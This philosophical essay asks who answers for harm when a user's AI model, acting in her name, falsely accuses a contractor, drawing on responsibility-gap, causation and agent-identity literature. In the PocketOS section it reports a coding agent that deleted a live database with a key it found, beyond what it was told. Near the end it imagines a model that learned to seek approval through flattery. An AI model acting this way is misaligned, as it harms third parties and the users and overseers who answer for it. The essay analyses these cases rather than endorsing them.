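2. The manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator then answers for normal use, and the manufacturer for faults. If I burn my house down with a candle, I am responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
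3. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it has more information than the operator or works too fast.
5. So for some of the machine's acts, nobody has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias adds that society won't give up such machines, because it needs them for tasks that simpler ones can't do.

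One of the paper's examples is a vehicle on Mars that chooses its route using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed, each with a note of how hard the crossing was. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not tell it to, and the programmer can reply that the program was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered on Mars. Ana's assistant also acted on a record it had made itself, its earlier entry about the contractor.

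But Ana's entry was in ordinary language, so anyone who opened it could have read it. Matthias thinks that machines that store their knowledge in explicit symbols are less of a problem, since people can inspect and correct that knowledge, and that the main difficulty is with neural networks. The assistant is a neural network, but its weights changed because a company replaced them, not because they drifted during the night. The company chose when to do this and could test the new weights first.

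The weakest step in the argument is from "nobody could predict this act" to "nobody is responsible for it". The maker of a learning elevator can't predict that it will strand an executive on the 34th floor, but knows it will sometimes make mistakes. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, because a good average is no guarantee against errors. Yet people can answer for a general kind of error without foreseeing the particular one, as Ana does on the tool view. Matthias shows that no human chose this accusation, but someone may still have chosen to run an unreasonable risk of one, and responsibility falls to no one only if the risk was reasonable.

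### Which beliefs were Ana's?

Shared memory makes it harder to find out whether Ana ran an unreasonable risk. Matthias notes that holding people responsible partly means expecting them to be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked. The operator of the Mars vehicle can do this even if she doesn't know why the vehicle turned left, because she knows what she believed about the ground.

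Suppose the contractor phones Ana three weeks after the message. In the meantime, the assistant has helped her plan a budget and mentioned his "billing problems". She now seems to remember feeling uneasy about him in the spring, but she can't tell by thinking about it whether she did. If she did, she may have hinted at it in a message, and the entry may be a garbled version of her own suspicion. If she didn't, the suspicion came from the assistant and only feels like hers.

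The difference matters for the knowledge condition because, if Ana already doubted him before the message went out, she had a reason to check what the assistant might write. A date on the entry and a note of the messages behind it would help, but neither would show when her unease began. People lose track of where their beliefs came from even without AI. The new problem is that one source is part of the record Ana would use to check.

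This also gives her an excuse that is hard to disprove. I don't think it should fully clear her. If she merged her records with the assistant's when she could have kept them separate, her confusion is partly her own doing, much as a drunk driver's loss of control is.

### An agent without a mind

If no human had enough control, the assistant may seem to be the only candidate left for responsibility. The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks it is an agent, but one that understands nothing. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, describes AI as systems that solve problems and have serious consequences "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning".

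In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), Floridi compares AI to a dishwasher, which gets plates as clean as a person would but works differently and is a different kind of thing. He also imagines a person and an AI assembling the same million-piece puzzle of a painting. The person sees the picture, but to the AI the pieces are blank and white, and it matches them only by shape.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes what Floridi calls the standard view, on which an agent must have mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that lead to intentional action. If the assistant has none, it isn't an agent, and we are back to calling it a tool. On Floridi's own view, the assistant acted without understanding what it was doing. It then made the accusation but can't deserve blame for it. The same will be true whenever such a system acts unsupervised,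 so responsibility gaps would be routine.

The dishwasher example shows that two different processes can give the same result, but not which process occurs inside a language model. Floridi offers analogies on that question, but no test. Today's assistants often respond to objections, which is much of what the control condition requires, but this doesn't settle whether they could deserve blame.

Floridi doesn't excuse the companies either. In the interview, he complains that the people driving AI are accountable only to markets. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) notes, as Brinsa does, that companies may escape blame by calling their models agents. Ana's provider would obviously benefit from a theory on which the assistant acted and nobody is to blame.

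### The wish for someone to blame

Suppose an insurer pays the contractor his 10,000 euros the next day. He may still be angry and want to know who did this to him. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* separates this wish from the need for money. Danaher thinks gaps in compensation are fairly easy to fill, for example with insurance funds or with strict liability, under which people pay for a harm even if they weren't at fault, but that it is harder to find someone to blame.

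Danaher argues that when something causes a moral harm, people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. The robots won't deserve punishment, because they probably lack the required mental capacities. Their makers often won't either, because they neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it. People will therefore want to punish someone when no one deserves it, a mismatch Danaher calls the retribution gap.

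The psychological half of the argument has decent support. Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and others in which the punishments people prefer depend on how much the offender deserves. After the 2008 financial crisis, much of the public wanted individual bankers punished and wasn't satisfied with fines for banks.

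The other half faces an objection that Danaher raises and largely accepts. Someone who believes in retribution believes in punishing people who deserve it. If nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is escaping punishment they deserve, so there is a frustrated desire to punish but no gap in justice.

Danaher thinks the desire is still dangerous. People may lose respect for a legal system that never finds the culprit they expect, or they may settle for a scapegoat. As a historical warning, the paper cites Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes.

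Danaher also holds that retributive blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary carelessness isn't enough. Even if Ana was careless enough about the permission she gave that a court might make her pay damages, there might still be no one who deserves the contractor's anger.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries about nearly the opposite problem. Elish argues that the human nearest to a highly automated system can take the blame for it, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the system, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

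Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. One headline was "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident". But managers had ignored trouble with the filters for weeks and told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

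Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but argues that they were acting on wrong information in a room that other people had designed.

Something similar could easily happen to Ana. She relies on the memory summary as the operators relied on their control panel, and if it leaves out the false entry, she is as badly informed as they were. A hybrid agent also makes her even easier to blame than an operator, because the contractor sees her name on the message and may never learn that there was an update.

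Still, she isn't quite a crumple zone. The operators were working a night shift at a panel their employer had given them, whereas Ana chose her assistant, decided what it could do, and benefited from it every day. It is fair for her to bear some of the blame, but it would be unfair to put all of it on her just because the provider is out of sight.

Elish's and Danaher's views are compatible, because people are likely to find a scapegoat when nobody deserves to be held responsible. A good way to test whether someone is a scapegoat is to ask what they could have done differently with the information they had.

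### Do existing practices already cover such cases?

Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, rejected this view in a 2021 article, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Tigard argues that holding someone responsible can mean treating an act as a sign of their character, asking them for their reasons, or making them bear the consequences. One of these practices can apply without the others, and people have always adapted them to new cases, so if one doesn't fit what an AI did, another may.

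There are many precedents for this. Parents apologise for small children, and dog owners pay for bites. In an example from Matthias's paper, a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of their own. Nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. So sometimes nobody was responsible even before machines could learn, and society's moral framework survived. The law has adapted too, as California's did with AB 316.

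I think this reply succeeds for most of what the contractor needs, because he can get an explanation, a correction and his money even if nobody deserves blame.

This doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. A defender of the gap can accept all these practices and say they manage the gap without closing it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether undeserved harm with no culprit is a special problem or just bad luck. The harm here feels worse than a lightning strike because someone was falsely called a cheat, but Ana can correct that falsehood.

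The greater danger is declaring a responsibility gap too early. We can't know that nobody was at fault until someone has checked whether Ana ignored a warning and whether the provider skipped a test.

### Degrees of responsibility

Perhaps several people are responsible, each to a degree. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to measure this in *Responsibility and Blame*. An event has degree 0 if it didn't cause the outcome. Otherwise, its degree of responsibility is

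1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote on the winning side is already decisive and has degree 1.

Suppose that Ana's permission, the false memory entry and the provider's update were each necessary for the client to receive an accusation. The outcome then depends on each of them without any other change, so k = 0 and all three have degree 1.

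Suppose instead that, given the permission, either the entry or the update was enough to produce the accusation. The old model would have repeated the false entry, and the new model would have accused the contractor even without it, by misreading an invoice. The actual message relied on both the entry and the invoice. The permission still has degree 1. The entry becomes decisive only if we undo the update, which is one change, so its degree is 1/2. The update's degree is also 1/2, because it becomes decisive only if we remove the entry.

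Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" a given act or event. This test would clear both the entry and the update if applied to each separately. Lawyers know this problem well, and Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the approach with one of their solutions, the NESS test. Under that test, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, so the entry and the update both count as causes.

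The degree of responsibility also depends on what actually happened that night. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit it together, each throw has degree 1/2. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's throw has degree 0, although his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. So if a log showed that the message had used only the entry, the update's degree would drop to 0.

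These degrees measure how close each event was to being decisive. Many events can be decisive at once, so the degrees are not shares of a whole. They add up to 3 when every cause was necessary, to 2 when either the entry or the update was enough, and to 6 in the 6–5 vote. If a court charged the full 10,000-euro loss for each of three degrees of 1, it would collect 30,000 euros.

### Splitting the 10,000 euros

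To divide a fixed sum, we need something else, such as the method that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It puts the causes in every possible order, charges each one for the loss it adds when it arrives, and averages the results. For n causes, the share of cause i is

Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other causes, |S| is the number of causes in S, and v(S) is the loss that S would have produced by itself. Here v is always either 0 or 10,000 euros.

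Three causes can occur in six possible orders. If all three are necessary, the loss occurs only when the last one arrives, and each cause is last in two of the six orders. If the permission plus either the entry or the update is enough, the permission triggers the loss when it comes second or third, which happens in four orders. The entry and the update each trigger it in only one order, when they come second, right after the permission.

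| Cause | Degree, all necessary | Shapley share | Degree, entry or update enough | Shapley share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | 1 | €3,333 | 1 | €6,667 |
| False entry | 1 | €3,333 | 1/2 | €1,667 |
| Update | 1 | €3,333 | 1/2 | €1,667 |
| Total | 3 | €10,000 | 2 | €10,000 |

(The shares are rounded.) Ana's share doubles in the second version, although she did the same thing. This is because the software had more faults, which made each one less important. I find that hard to accept as a verdict on who should pay.

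The formula also divides the money among causes, so someone still has to decide who is responsible for each cause. Ana gave the permission and the provider made the update, but the assistant wrote the entry, using Ana's messages and the provider's older weights. If Ana could have read and corrected the entry, its share is plausibly hers. If the older weights were faulty, the share is the provider's. If neither is true, no one is responsible for that share, which leaves a responsibility gap of 3,333 euros.

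The shares depend just as much on how we count the causes. If we treat the entry and the update as a single cause, the provider's model, then Ana and the provider owe 5,000 euros each in both versions. If we add the client's decision to believe the message as a fourth necessary cause, each share falls to 2,500 euros. Shapley's method doesn't determine which list is right. This may not matter to the contractor, since many legal systems let a victim claim the whole sum from any one of several wrongdoers and leave the wrongdoers to divide it among themselves.

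### How much blame?

Degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern add a degree of blame, which is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

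Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also consider what else a person could have done and what it would have cost. Their blameworthiness for doing a when a′ was possible is

δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

Here δ is how much more likely the harm was with a than with a′ (or 0 if it was no more likely), and c is the cost of each action. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs reduce blame. A person's overall blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative a′.

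The numbers below are invented, with costs in hours of Ana's time.

| Ana's options | Chance of a false accusation within a year | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad permission (what she did) | 5% | 0 hours |
| Approve messages about third parties | 1% | 5 hours |
| Approve every message | 0.5% | 60 hours |

With N = 100, failing to check messages about third parties gives 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038. Failing to check every message gives only 0.045 × 0.40 = 0.018, because checking them all would have been a heavy burden. Her blameworthiness is the larger figure, 0.038. If we care less about her time and set N = 1,000, the figures become 0.0398 and 0.0423, and she should have approved every message. The choice of N cannot be settled by the mathematics.

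The choice of probabilities matters more. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't think we should always use the person's own estimate. In their example, a doctor was too lazy to read a warning about a drug, and we should judge the doctor by what reading it would have revealed. Suppose Ana ignored a notice that the new model made more claims about people. If the notice should have raised her estimate to 20%, and checking messages about third parties would have cut that to 2%, her blameworthiness at N = 100 is 0.18 × 0.95 = 0.171, more than four times as high.

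Without the notice, nobody's blameworthiness is high. If another week of testing would have cut the risk from 5% to 2% at almost no cost per customer, the provider's blameworthiness is about 0.03. Adding Ana's 0.038 gives a total of less than 0.07 for a harm that certainly happened, which looks like a responsibility gap.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find a similar shortfall among fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. Each fisherman has low blameworthiness because holding back alone would have changed little. They suggest treating the fishermen as one agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1 because together they could have saved the fish. They leave open how to divide that blame among the individuals.

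This doesn't work for Ana and her provider. The risk was 5%, so even together they couldn't have cut it by more than five percentage points, and their joint figure can't exceed 0.05. The fishermen's blame seems to vanish because there are many of them, whereas Ana's and the provider's is small because the harm was unlikely. Most ordinary accidents are unlikely too, and we don't usually think they leave behind blame that somebody has to bear.

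### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion of PocketOS's live database in April 2026 looks at first like one of Matthias's responsibility gaps, because nobody told the coding agent to erase anything.

But the deletion depended on more than the agent's bad decision, because someone had left a key that could erase live storage in a file the agent could read, and the hosting service carried out the command. If all three were necessary, each has degree 1, and Shapley's method would assign a third of the loss to each. People routinely decide where to keep a key and how much power to give it, and safer choices would probably have been easy. Someone can answer for those decisions without a new theory of responsibility.

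Elish's warning applies here too. Whoever left the key in the file or gave the agent its task would be the easiest person to blame, but the people who designed the agent and the hosting service may have had at least as much control. The agent's own decision is the best candidate for a responsibility gap, but whether there is one depends partly on what the developer knew. If tests had already shown that the agent tended to work around obstacles with whatever access it could find, the developer could have foreseen this kind of act, though not this particular deletion.

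## Where one agent ends and another begins

If the assistant is Ana's delegate, or half of a responsible pair, it must still exist when the contractor complains. By then Ana may have bought a new laptop, copied her files, received another update or switched to a different company's model. Whether she still has the assistant that accused him depends on what we count as the assistant, which could be the hardware, the memory, the weights, or whatever system pursues a goal.

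| Line drawn around | New laptop | Memory copied to a second machine | Weights updated | Moved to another company's model | What accused the contractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Different assistant | Two assistants | Same | Same, if it runs on the same machine | The old laptop |
| Memory | Same | Two claimants to be the same one | Same | Same | Whatever continues the record |
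| Weights | Same | One, if both machines use the same weights | Different | Different | The model installed that evening |
| Goals | Same | One, while both copies want the same thing | Depends on whether its goals changed | Depends on whether its goals changed | Whatever was adjusting its behaviour to get a result |

Ana is the same person throughout. If the assistant is only her tool, none of these changes affects what she is accountable for, just as a driver who hit a cyclist can't escape blame by selling the car. The changes matter if the assistant or the pair is supposed to be accountable.

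### Hardware

Hardware is a poor boundary for language models, even though it is the easiest one to see. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, and that a single chip may process many people's conversations at once. When a conversation moves to another server, the new machine usually reprocesses the transcript with the same weights, which rebuilds the old machine's internal state almost exactly. Thick identity, as Arbel and colleagues define it, doesn't require physical continuity either.

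An assistant can move between personal computers with little interruption. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, moved a working assistant from a laptop to a desktop and back, and it kept its private memory and the records of 22 past tasks. So replacing Ana's laptop doesn't change who is accountable for the message, although she should keep the old machine's logs.

The same line works well for Ana herself, because people keep track of one another mainly by their bodies, and nobody can copy hers or run it in two places. But we can't track the AI half of a hybrid agent by its hardware, so identifying Ana by her body doesn't tell us whether we have found the right pair.

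### Memory

Zhao and Zhao define a persistent agent by what it carries from one machine to the next: its recorded identity, its memory and its own software, including its prompts and tools. The model, the harness, the computer and the chat accounts through which people reach it are replaceable.

Zhao and Zhao moved the same assistant from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, which replaced both its harness and its model, and then from Slack to Telegram. Its identity and memory files did not change. In a separate supervised study, they passed very simple tasks, such as adding three numbers and recalling a marker, from Codex to Muse and back five times. Each task was completed correctly on the first attempt. As they acknowledge, these results show that the records survive a move, but they don't show that the assistant behaves the same afterwards.

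On this view, Ana could move her assistant to another company's model and it would still be the assistant that accused the contractor. She would plausibly describe it that way. But the view is awkward if the assistant is supposed to bear consequences, because a court that ordered its model to be retrained after the move would be ordering the new company to retrain a model that had never written to the client.

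Copying an assistant causes more trouble. Suppose the morning after the message, Ana copies everything from her assistant to a second machine for a business partner. Both assistants now have her name and a record of sending the accusation. Zhao and Zhao's rule is that "Copying memory does not copy authority". Their software locks the old assistant before activating the new one, so only one can continue as the original. The other can be a declared replica or a separate descendant. This works as long as the copies cooperate. A copy with its own working passwords could keep acting anyway, and the email company or the bank would have to block it.

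A rival account gives copies a stronger claim to being the same self. In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), Yoshizawa and Kanai propose that whether two systems are the same functional self depends on how similar their present memories, beliefs and goals are, and how similarly they use them, not on how they came to have them. On this view, if a system starts out with an invented past, that past is part of its self.

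The proposal doesn't work for assigning blame, though it may be reasonable for Yoshizawa and Kanai's purpose, which is to work out which AI systems might have interests of their own. If someone loads a new assistant with a record of having accused the contractor, that assistant still hasn't accused anyone. And the accusation still came from Ana's assistant even if it later loses the record. To find out who did something, we need to know what happened, and a memory is only evidence of that.

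However, copying does spread the false entry. Ana's partner had nothing to do with the original message, but would be accountable for letting the second assistant repeat it after learning it was false.

### Weights

When a model is replaced in the middle of a conversation, the new one receives the text so far but not the old one's internal state. In an example Beckmann and Butlin give, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and found that it had represented the word "rabbit" before it started writing the line. A different model that took over after the line's first two words, "His hunger", would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line differently.

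Beckmann and Butlin conclude that if language models have minds at all, a conversation that switches from one model to another has more than one. They favour counting a model's activity in a single conversation as one candidate mind, which they call a virtual instance. On that count, Ana's false entry and the message based on it came from two agents connected by a note, because the old model wrote the entry and the new model wrote the message. The agent that sent the message would also have ended with that night's task, quite possibly before the client read it.

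They also take seriously the idea that a mind is a model's stable persona, either within one conversation or across all the conversations where it appears. The wider version gives an agent that lasts until the next update, but the agent that accused the contractor would then also have been planning a stranger's holiday at that moment. Neither version helps much with accountability, because the narrower one gives an agent that vanishes within minutes and the wider one gives an agent that works for everybody. The provider is easier to find. It set both the old weights and the new ones, so it can't avoid questions about the message by retiring the model that wrote it.

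People can test whether an update makes a practical difference. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models from different developers the same persona and memories. The persona was an office assistant that regarded rules as non-negotiable, and the memories described three occasions when it had refused to cut corners. In 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields, the models had to choose whether to follow a rule, sometimes under pressure from a deadline or a manager.

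Only some swaps changed the assistant's behavior by more than the ordinary variation between runs of one model. The shared persona and memories made one model much more compliant but had a negligible effect on the other two. Before each scenario, all the models had also promised to comply if policy and pressure conflicted. Ana would therefore learn very little by asking her assistant whether the update had changed it.

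These swaps were between different developers' models, and the researchers wrote the memories themselves. Updating a model to its next version might change an assistant's behaviour less, and six years of real messages might keep it steadier than three short anecdotes.

Memory can also pass on the old model's habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model begin a series of connected tasks and another finish it with the first model's history. In online shopping, a small model that inherited a larger one's history wrote more detailed searches and paid more attention to checking its work, and its success rate rose by about 35 percentage points. When the larger model inherited the small one's history, it mentioned budgets and verification much less than usual, and large models generally did worse after this kind of handover. The pattern remained when the researchers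 compared only runs in which the two models had succeeded and failed at the same earlier tasks, so the inherited results alone don't explain it.

The effect was weaker when the new model received summaries instead of full histories. Ana's memory entries are short notes, so they probably carry over few habits. Her archive could carry over more, because it includes every message the old model wrote in her name. If the old model had a habit of passing on unchecked complaints, the new one might pick it up from those messages. We then couldn't blame the new weights just because they were in use that night.

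When the provider compares the old and new models, it should therefore also run the new one without the false entry, to separate the effect of the weights from that of the memory. Like Kang and colleagues, it should repeat the same runs to see how much the results vary by chance. Suppose the old model makes the accusation in 2% of runs with the entry, while the new model makes it in 40% with the entry and 35% without. The weights are then doing most of the work. If the figures are 38%, 40% and 1%, the entry is to blame, and the update hardly mattered. (These numbers are invented.)

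### Identities that models accept

An AI model can also describe its own boundary in different ways, and developers can influence which one it uses. Loi's *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists the six identities that Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish in *The Artificial Self* (2026). A model might identify with its weights, a single instance, the collective of instances, a lineage of successive versions, a character, or the larger system of model, memory and tools.

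The assistant would answer the contractor differently under each of these. If it identifies with one conversation, it can tell him that another instance wrote the message. If it identifies with its lineage, it should accept that it wrote both the entry and the message, despite the update. The larger system is closest to what Ana would call her assistant. None of the six is a person and an AI together.

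Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues tested whether models would adopt these identities and whether doing so changed their behaviour. Yoshizawa and Kanai cite the work as showing that how an identity is framed can influence what models do and what they report about themselves. The framing therefore matters for safety, and whoever writes it bears some responsibility for the results.

In one experiment, a model received an identity in its instructions and then rated, on a five-point scale, how much it would like to switch to each of several others. Models strongly disliked a version of the weights identity that researchers had added contradictions to. This might suggest that models have some independent sense of which identities make sense for them.

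A later extension of the experiment had more mixed results. It added a contradictory version of each of the six identities and ran 4,200 trials with five models. On average, the models still preferred every coherent identity to its contradictory version. But they rated a contradictory identity much higher when it was the one in their own instructions. In 36 of 48 setups, it received the highest average rating of all the options. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for much of this effect, but even Claude Opus 4.6, which usually noticed the contradictions, sometimes excused them.

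As Loi points out, a model may adopt a boundary without that showing the boundary is the true one. If the assistant tells the contractor "that was an earlier version, not me", it may only be repeating what its instructions imply. The experiments also involved only models. Telling an assistant that it is part of Ana might well change what it does in her name. It might also change Ana, for example by making her less inclined to check its messages, but testing that would require an experiment that includes people.

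Loi writes about how readers recognise an AI's character. People often feel that a text is typical of Claude without being able to say what Claude is. Loi suggests that they may be picking up a real pattern of behaviour, if they can still identify Claude's texts in blinded tests that remove brand names and familiar phrases. Even then, recognising the pattern wouldn't identify the source, since another model or a human parodist could reproduce it. Similarly, Ana's client may have believed the accusation because it sounded like Ana, but a model that has read six years of her messages can sound like her on its first night.

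### A causal test for agents

The remaining criterion is goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay where it is even if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent, because it would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price.

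Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now swap the probabilities for the cheese and let the mouse learn about the change. If it starts going left, it is adapting to the consequences of its choice, which makes it an agent.

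We can find out what the mouse wants by breaking the link between its position and the cheese. If it gets the cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it stops adapting to changes in the ice. The cheese is therefore its goal, and its position matters only as a means of getting it.

For Ana's case, we can draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Her permission, the memory entry and the client's email all have arrows to the assistant's message. The message has arrows to the contractor's work and to the client's satisfaction, and the client's satisfaction has an arrow to Ana's income. Each item also has a rule that determines how it responds to its causes. The rule for the message consists largely of the weights, and the provider's training has an arrow to that rule. The rule for the permission is the way Ana decides what to allow.

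To run the test, we would change how the client reacts, so that accusations make the client angry with Ana instead of grateful. We would make sure that both Ana and the assistant knew about the change, and watch what each did over many simulated emails. We could then stop Ana's income from depending on the client's satisfaction, for instance by guaranteeing her the same pay, and see who still tries to please the client.

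| Result | What it indicates |
| --- | --- |
| Ana narrows the permission, and the assistant behaves as before within it | One agent, Ana, using a tool |
| The assistant stops making accusations, and Ana changes nothing | One agent, the assistant, at least in this matter |
| Both adapt, but once Ana's pay is guaranteed, only the assistant still tries to please the client | Two agents with different goals |
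| Both adapt, and both stop trying to please the client once her pay is guaranteed | One agent, according to the test |
| Neither adapts | No agent within the pair |

If neither adapts, the agent may include the process that produced the system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater someone has rewired to cool the room. The thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by trial and error, because the policy is frozen after training. An assistant with fixed weights can still respond to consequences that it reads about in its memory or input, so it may pass the test by itself. If it doesn't, the test suggests that the agent is the provider and the model together, and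 that Ana isn't part of it.

The test is known to fail in the case that matters most for hybrid agents, where Ana and the assistant adapt together in pursuit of the same thing. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a theoretical case in which a robot helps a human and both want exactly the same outcome. Their procedure labels the two as a single agent, which they regard as a mistake. A perfectly loyal assistant and a true merger of person and machine would therefore give the same result, so the test can show that Ana and her assistant are two agents but not that they are one.

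Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition about recall might fix this, but leave it for later work. Roughly, a single agent can usually draw on what it knew when it made its earlier decisions, whereas partners often have to guess what the other knew. In their example, the human knows what she wants and the robot has to work it out from what she does. If recall is what separates one agent from two, shared memory would be a reason to treat a pair as one agent. Ana and her assistant would do poorly on this test, since she had never seen the false entry and the assistant had no access to what she knew but hadn't written down.

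The answer also depends on how much detail the graph includes. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, one part of an AI system, the critic, predicts how well each action would turn out, and another part, the actor, takes the action with the best prediction. A detailed graph shows two agents, because the critic is trying to predict accurately and the actor is trying to choose the action the critic rates highest. A coarser graph shows one agent trying to get a reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as accurate. But drawing the detailed graph and treating the critic as the only agent is misleading, because then nothing in the system appears to be trying to affect the world.

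People could make the same mistake about Ana. If the assistant ranks possible replies and she sends whichever is at the top, the two of them together are steering the client, even though she can say that she was only following its advice and the provider can say that the assistant was only making predictions. Someone investigating what went wrong needs the detailed graph to see whether the ranking or Ana's habit of accepting it was at fault. The coarse graph is enough for the client, who only wants to know whether to trust messages from Ana's address.

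The full test would be hard to run on a real person, who can't be reset between trials and might not behave naturally in a simulation. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, commented on zac_kenton's forum post about it that the paper's main value is conceptual clarification, and that whether it leads to practical algorithms is "almost irrelevant". A mouse can pass the test, so passing doesn't make something blameworthy.

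Even as a thought experiment, though, the test detects a difference that the other three lines miss. Suppose the old model tried to please clients only as far as that helped Ana, while the new one, like the version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, had learned to seek approval for its own sake. The laptop and the memory would be unchanged, but the test, which had found no difference between Ana's goals and the assistant's, would now find two agents. The assistant would have sent the accusation to please the client, whether or not that served Ana, and the provider would have to explain why its model had acquired a goal that she didn't share.

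## Whether the person still controls what is done in their name

The control condition depends on whose reasons guided the act, which is often unclear when a person and an AI act under one name. Ana could control an assistant that has goals of its own, as a rider can control a horse that wants to go home. She could also lose control of an assistant that has no goals, as a driver can lose control of a car.

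### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of this kind of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In one example, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls, and she steers right. If she had tried to go any other way, her instructor would have taken over and steered right. Sally couldn't have made the car go another way, but she still guided it. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control and think it is all the control that responsibility requires.

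On the night of the accusation, Ana was more like the instructor. She wasn't steering, and although she could have taken over by withdrawing her permission, she was asleep.

A person has guidance control of an act if the process that leads to it, or mechanism, responds to reasons and is the person's own. Deliberation and habit are examples of mechanisms. To respond well enough, a mechanism must let the person recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. It must also lead the person to act on a good reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks this last requirement is too weak. He imagines a man so afraid of going outside that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, although he would leave the house if it were on fire. That he would flee a fire hardly shows that he could have gone to the wedding.

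Ana's assistant might well meet both requirements. Suppose we rerun that night with an added note in the assistant's memory that the contractor had agreed his days off with Ana. If the assistant then leaves out the accusation, it has responded to a reason, but the mechanism must also be Ana's.

According to Fischer and Ravizza, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They see that what they do through it affects the world, they accept that others may fairly blame or praise them for it, and they have good evidence for both attitudes. Children do this gradually, as adults hold them to account for what they do out of habit or temper. People don't have to take responsibility again for every act, so a man who has accepted that he answers for what he says when angry is also responsible for what he says the next time he loses his temper.

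Ana could take responsibility for her assistant in much the same way. If she spent a month reading what it sent, correcting it and apologising for its mistakes, it would become natural for her to say "I gave you the wrong date" about a message she never typed. But the model that accused the contractor had been running for only a few hours. If surgeons secretly changed how someone deliberates, the new process wouldn't be that person's own the next morning. An update may be a smaller change, and Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for when an altered mechanism counts as a new one.

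This account also seems to reward people who refuse to take responsibility, since they would never own what their assistants do. We can avoid that result by looking at the permission, which Ana gave through her own ordinary deliberation. *Owning Decisions* distinguishes whether a person knew about and controlled an act from whether the act is attributable to them, meaning it expresses something about them. The accusation expressed nothing about Ana, who had never suspected the contractor. But her permission made no exception for messages about third parties, so it may express how little she thought about those people.

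### Devices that create or undermine a moral agent

A device can also change the person's ability to respond to reasons. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, explore this with invented but technically plausible devices. They assume that a moral agent can choose freely, can deliberate about what to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on that deliberation. For each of these conditions, they describe one person who meets it only with a device's help and another whose device stops them from meeting it.

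| Condition | The device enables it | The device undermines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free choice | A smart shirt improves impulse control for Mari, who has severe borderline personality disorder | A planning app prompts Reko all day, until his choices come from the app |
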